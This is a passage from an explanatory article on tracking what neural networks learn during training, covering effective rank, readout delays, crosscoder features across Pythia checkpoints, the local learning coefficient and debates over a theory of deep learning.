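For example, the learning rate that gave VICReg the highest rank also gave the best accuracy, 59.7%. Choosing the learning rate by α-ReQ, a rival measure based on how quickly the eigenvalues decay, gave only 36.2%. RankMe's largest error was on a setting of DINO, a clustering method, where the model with the highest rank had 53.3% accuracy and the best model had 54.6%.

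A high rank doesn't guarantee a good model. On a dataset of car photographs, the VICReg model with the highest rank was not the best one. Garrido and colleagues also warn against using rank to compare different training methods, because rank is only one factor in performance.

A low rank also doesn't prove that information is missing. Suppose a model places four classes in tight clusters at 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a line. The embeddings have a rank of one, but a classifier that finds the nearest cluster can separate all four. In practice, however, Garrido and colleagues found that RankMe predicted the accuracy of nearest-neighbour and other nonlinear classifiers about as well as it did for linear ones.

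The effective rank of the embeddings can't be used to identify what their directions represent. Randomly shuffling the embeddings among the photographs only reorders the rows of the embedding table, so the singular values and effective rank stay the same. But the embeddings no longer contain any information about their photographs.

Garrido and colleagues compared finished models, so the link they found between higher effective rank and better performance may not hold across checkpoints from a single run. In Pythia and OLMo-2, later checkpoints often had a lower effective rank and answered more questions correctly. A JEPA that has learned few embedding directions halfway through training may already be close to the rank budget described by De Melo Costa and colleagues, in which case it will learn few more.

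### What equal losses rule out

When a checkpoint does equally well on real data and on a low-order clone, higher-order structure isn't yet improving its predictions overall. But the network may already be learning that structure internally, which researchers call hidden progress.

The two-layer model of Rende and colleagues has output a(x + (bx)²) and needs the weight b to use third-order interactions. If b grows from 0.001 to 0.01, the coefficient of the squared term grows a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁶a to 10⁻⁴a. The model has then made substantial progress toward using these interactions, but the term is still too small to visibly change the loss.

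In a language model, the final step, called the readout, can also delay improvements in the output. The readout is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final hidden state, the vector that the earlier layers produce.

Suppose the final hidden state is (0.2, 1) after a plural subject and (0.2, −1) after a singular one. If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), "are" scores 0.2 higher than "is" in both cases. The model always predicts "are", so it is right half the time, even though the second number in the hidden state identifies the correct verb perfectly. If the difference between the rows changes to (1, 0.5) while the hidden states stay the same, the score differences become 0.7 and −0.3, and the model is always right.

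In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia-6.9B's hidden states encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the model used that information to choose a verb. They gave the model phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared its scores for the singular and plural verbs. At step 512, the model chose at chance, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, could identify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly. A probe given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so the choice of words alone didn't explain the result.

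A more developed readout doesn't necessarily close the gap. For this task, He et al. tried readouts from other intermediate checkpoints on the step-512 hidden states, and the best scored at chance. A later readout did help with ordinary next-token prediction. In Pythia-1B, applying the step-1,000 readout to hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats.

In another experiment, models with 31 million parameters differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a rate four times the baseline, the readout developed earlier, and after 270 million tokens the loss was 1.20 nats lower than in the baseline run. By the end of training, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. An early difference between two runs can therefore come from how quickly their readouts learn, with little effect on the final result. The experiment used one run per setting, and the readout held about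 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

A clone test depends on the same readout, so equal losses at step 512 wouldn't mean that the hidden states lack higher-order information. Probes can detect some of this information, but only for properties that researchers think to test and have labelled examples of. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model will ever use the information.

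Averaging the loss can hide progress too. If a model improves by half a bit on 1% of tokens, its average loss falls by only 0.005 bits. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which sudden improvements in particular skills became visible only when researchers split a smooth loss curve by type of example.

### Following features across checkpoints

Probes test for properties that researchers choose in advance. To look for features in a model's hidden vectors without choosing them first, researchers can use dictionary methods, which write each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The researchers then examine the text that activates each entry most strongly.

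Training a separate dictionary for every checkpoint would make it hard to tell which features correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by training one dictionary on many checkpoints. If h(x, t) is the hidden vector for token x at checkpoint t, the crosscoder approximates it as

h(x, t) ≈ f₁(x)d₁(t) + f₂(x)d₂(t) + … + b(t)

Here fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on the token, dᵢ(t) is the feature's vector at checkpoint t, and b(t) is a vector that doesn't depend on the token. The activation fᵢ(x) is the same for all checkpoints. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features, so if a feature doesn't help to reconstruct a particular checkpoint, its vector there shrinks towards zero. The length of dᵢ(t) therefore measures how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

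*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. Once formed, they usually lasted, with most present in more than 60% of the checkpoints.

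In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Features that respond to the broader context, such as a passage being about computers, also formed mostly in that later period.

However, simplicity and timing were only moderately linked. Ge and colleagues had a language model score 100 features for complexity and compared the scores with when each feature was strongest. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing and is, on its own, a poor guide to when a feature will appear.

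Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after were almost perpendicular. A researcher who found a feature's direction at step 500 would probably not find the feature along that direction at step 2,000, even if it was still present.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features matter for a task. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if they set a feature to zero, then calculated each of three checkpoints' share of the total effect. For example, effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 would give shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

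Pythia-1B was examined after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early on, the important features often responded to particular words or word endings, such as "woman" or "-ans". Later ones responded to broader groups, such as plural nouns for people, prepositions and nouns derived from verbs. In the multilingual model BLOOM, some features specific to one language gave way to features shared by several.

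A model can keep learning features for a task after its accuracy levels off. Pythia's accuracy on these grammar tests passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but its features kept changing. The preposition feature's share rose from 0.01 at 4 billion tokens to 0.99 at 286 billion.

Interpreting these features takes judgement. Bayazit and colleagues note that early features are especially hard to interpret and that the choice of checkpoints affects the conclusions. They also estimate each feature's effect from gradients, which doesn't guarantee that the feature causes the behaviour.

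He et al. used a crosscoder on the readout weights instead of hidden vectors, so they didn't need to run text through the model. The choice of checkpoints mattered here too. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout features appeared early and then decayed, but the share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

### Comparing the timelines

Researchers have used several kinds of measurement on the Pythia models, so it is possible to compare their timing:

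| Change | Models | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest early loss on random unigram and bigram text | several sizes | 64–256 |
| Highest correlation with word frequency | 70M | 128 |
| Readout changes most | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 512–1,600 |
| Highest correlation with bigrams on real text | several sizes | about 1,000 |
| Most new features begin to form | 160M, 6.9B | about 1,000 |
| Previous-token features form | 6.9B | 1,000–5,000 |
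| Bigram subnetwork is most accurate | 1B | about 4,000 |
| Most induction and context features form | 6.9B | 10,000–100,000 |

Models consistently learn word frequencies first, then start forming most features at about the time their predictions most resemble bigrams. Ge et al. similarly divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. He et al. suggest that readout features that decay early may reflect the unigram stage, but the change from 24% to 0.02% makes this hard to confirm.

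Changes that seem to coincide around step 1,000 may be hundreds of steps apart, because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. The end of learning-rate warm-up, at about step 1,430, might also cause several changes at once. However, when He and colleagues halved the warm-up period in a 31-million-parameter model, the typical readout feature still peaked at the same checkpoint.

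Other models may not follow Pythia's pattern as closely. The readout of OLMo-2-7B also appeared to change most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, early in training, but this peak wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

Researchers who compare when induction appears in training need to distinguish attention heads from features. He and colleagues cite earlier work showing that induction heads form suddenly at about 1–2% of training in large models, or roughly steps 1,400 to 2,900 on Pythia's schedule. Most of the induction features found by Ge and colleagues form much later. An attention head may start working long before the model has all the features that depend on it.

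Matching features to the stages of effective rank is harder still. The early fall in rank happens while the learning rate is rising, and the new features might contribute to the expansion that follows. But thousands of features could appear without adding an independent direction, since the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M has 98,304 features and the model's hidden vectors have only 768 coordinates.

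### Stages in the shape of the loss

Another way to find stages is to measure how the loss changes when the weights move slightly. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) does this for transformers trained on language modelling and in-context linear regression. Its measure, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights can give the same predictions.

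The coefficient describes how quickly the set of nearby good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Suppose a model has one weight, w. If the loss is w², the weights with a loss below ε span a width of 2ε^(1/2), and the coefficient is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient.

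A higher coefficient means that fewer small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. If a model begins to depend on weights that previously had no effect, its coefficient can rise even while the loss curve looks smooth. Researchers can use changes in the coefficient to mark possible stages of training without first choosing a list of skills or features.

Like effective rank, however, the coefficient summarises a whole network in one number. It can help locate a change, but researchers need other tests to find out what changed. For instance, comparing the same checkpoints with n-gram counts could show whether a stage in the coefficient coincides with the model's move from unigrams to bigrams.

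### Can a theory predict what comes next?

The forecasting example works because the linear Barlow Twins model has an exact solution. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a comparable theory of real networks is beginning to emerge. They call it learning mechanics and expect it to predict averages over a whole network, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule.

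Part of their evidence is that solvable models and real networks often behave alike. For example, both learn some parts of a task before others. They also point out that, in practice, developers can predict a large model's final loss from its size, data and training compute, and can tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one.

They acknowledge that there is no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its data, and no agreed mathematical definition of a feature. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, but argue that partial theories can be useful before then.

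Critics accept that some theory of this kind is likely but doubt it will be broad or useful. They argue that the field has mostly explained patterns already known from experiments, and that simple toy models or trial and error could have produced its best practical result, the rules for reusing settings across model sizes. They also argue that a theory of averages won't reveal the algorithm inside a particular network. Others think the main thing missing is a theory of data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues reply that both are necessary, and they expect learning mechanics to work alongside research on individual features and circuits.

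For someone watching a training run, the objection about particular networks is the more serious one, since eigenvalues don't identify what a direction represents.

Biderman and colleagues argue for studying training without relying on one kind of theory. They criticise the habit of training a model and then fixing its bad behaviour, and propose three increasingly difficult tests of understanding: predicting a property before training ends, correcting a run that is going wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. They add that accurate prediction alone isn't enough, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict an outcome without explaining it.

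### Abilities and goals that appear late

Researchers can predict some of a model's later behaviour from early checkpoints. Pythia's hidden states contained information about whether a subject was singular or plural before the model could choose the right verb form. Biderman and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that a model's partly trained checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which text it will have memorised by the end of training.

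The absence of a feature is much weaker evidence than its presence. At 4 billion tokens, the preposition feature in Pythia-1B had almost no effect on the grammar tests, although it became important later. Some of the features that Ge and colleagues found also emerged only late in training, so a search of an early checkpoint could miss them.

These experiments covered grammar, repeated sequences, simple comparisons and memorisation, mostly in models trained only to predict text. None tested whether a model will develop a particular goal. He and colleagues propose testing whether probes can improve forecasts of safety-relevant capabilities, but they haven't done so. Goals would pose a further problem, because a probe needs labelled examples, and it's unclear what those would be for a goal the model hasn't formed yet.
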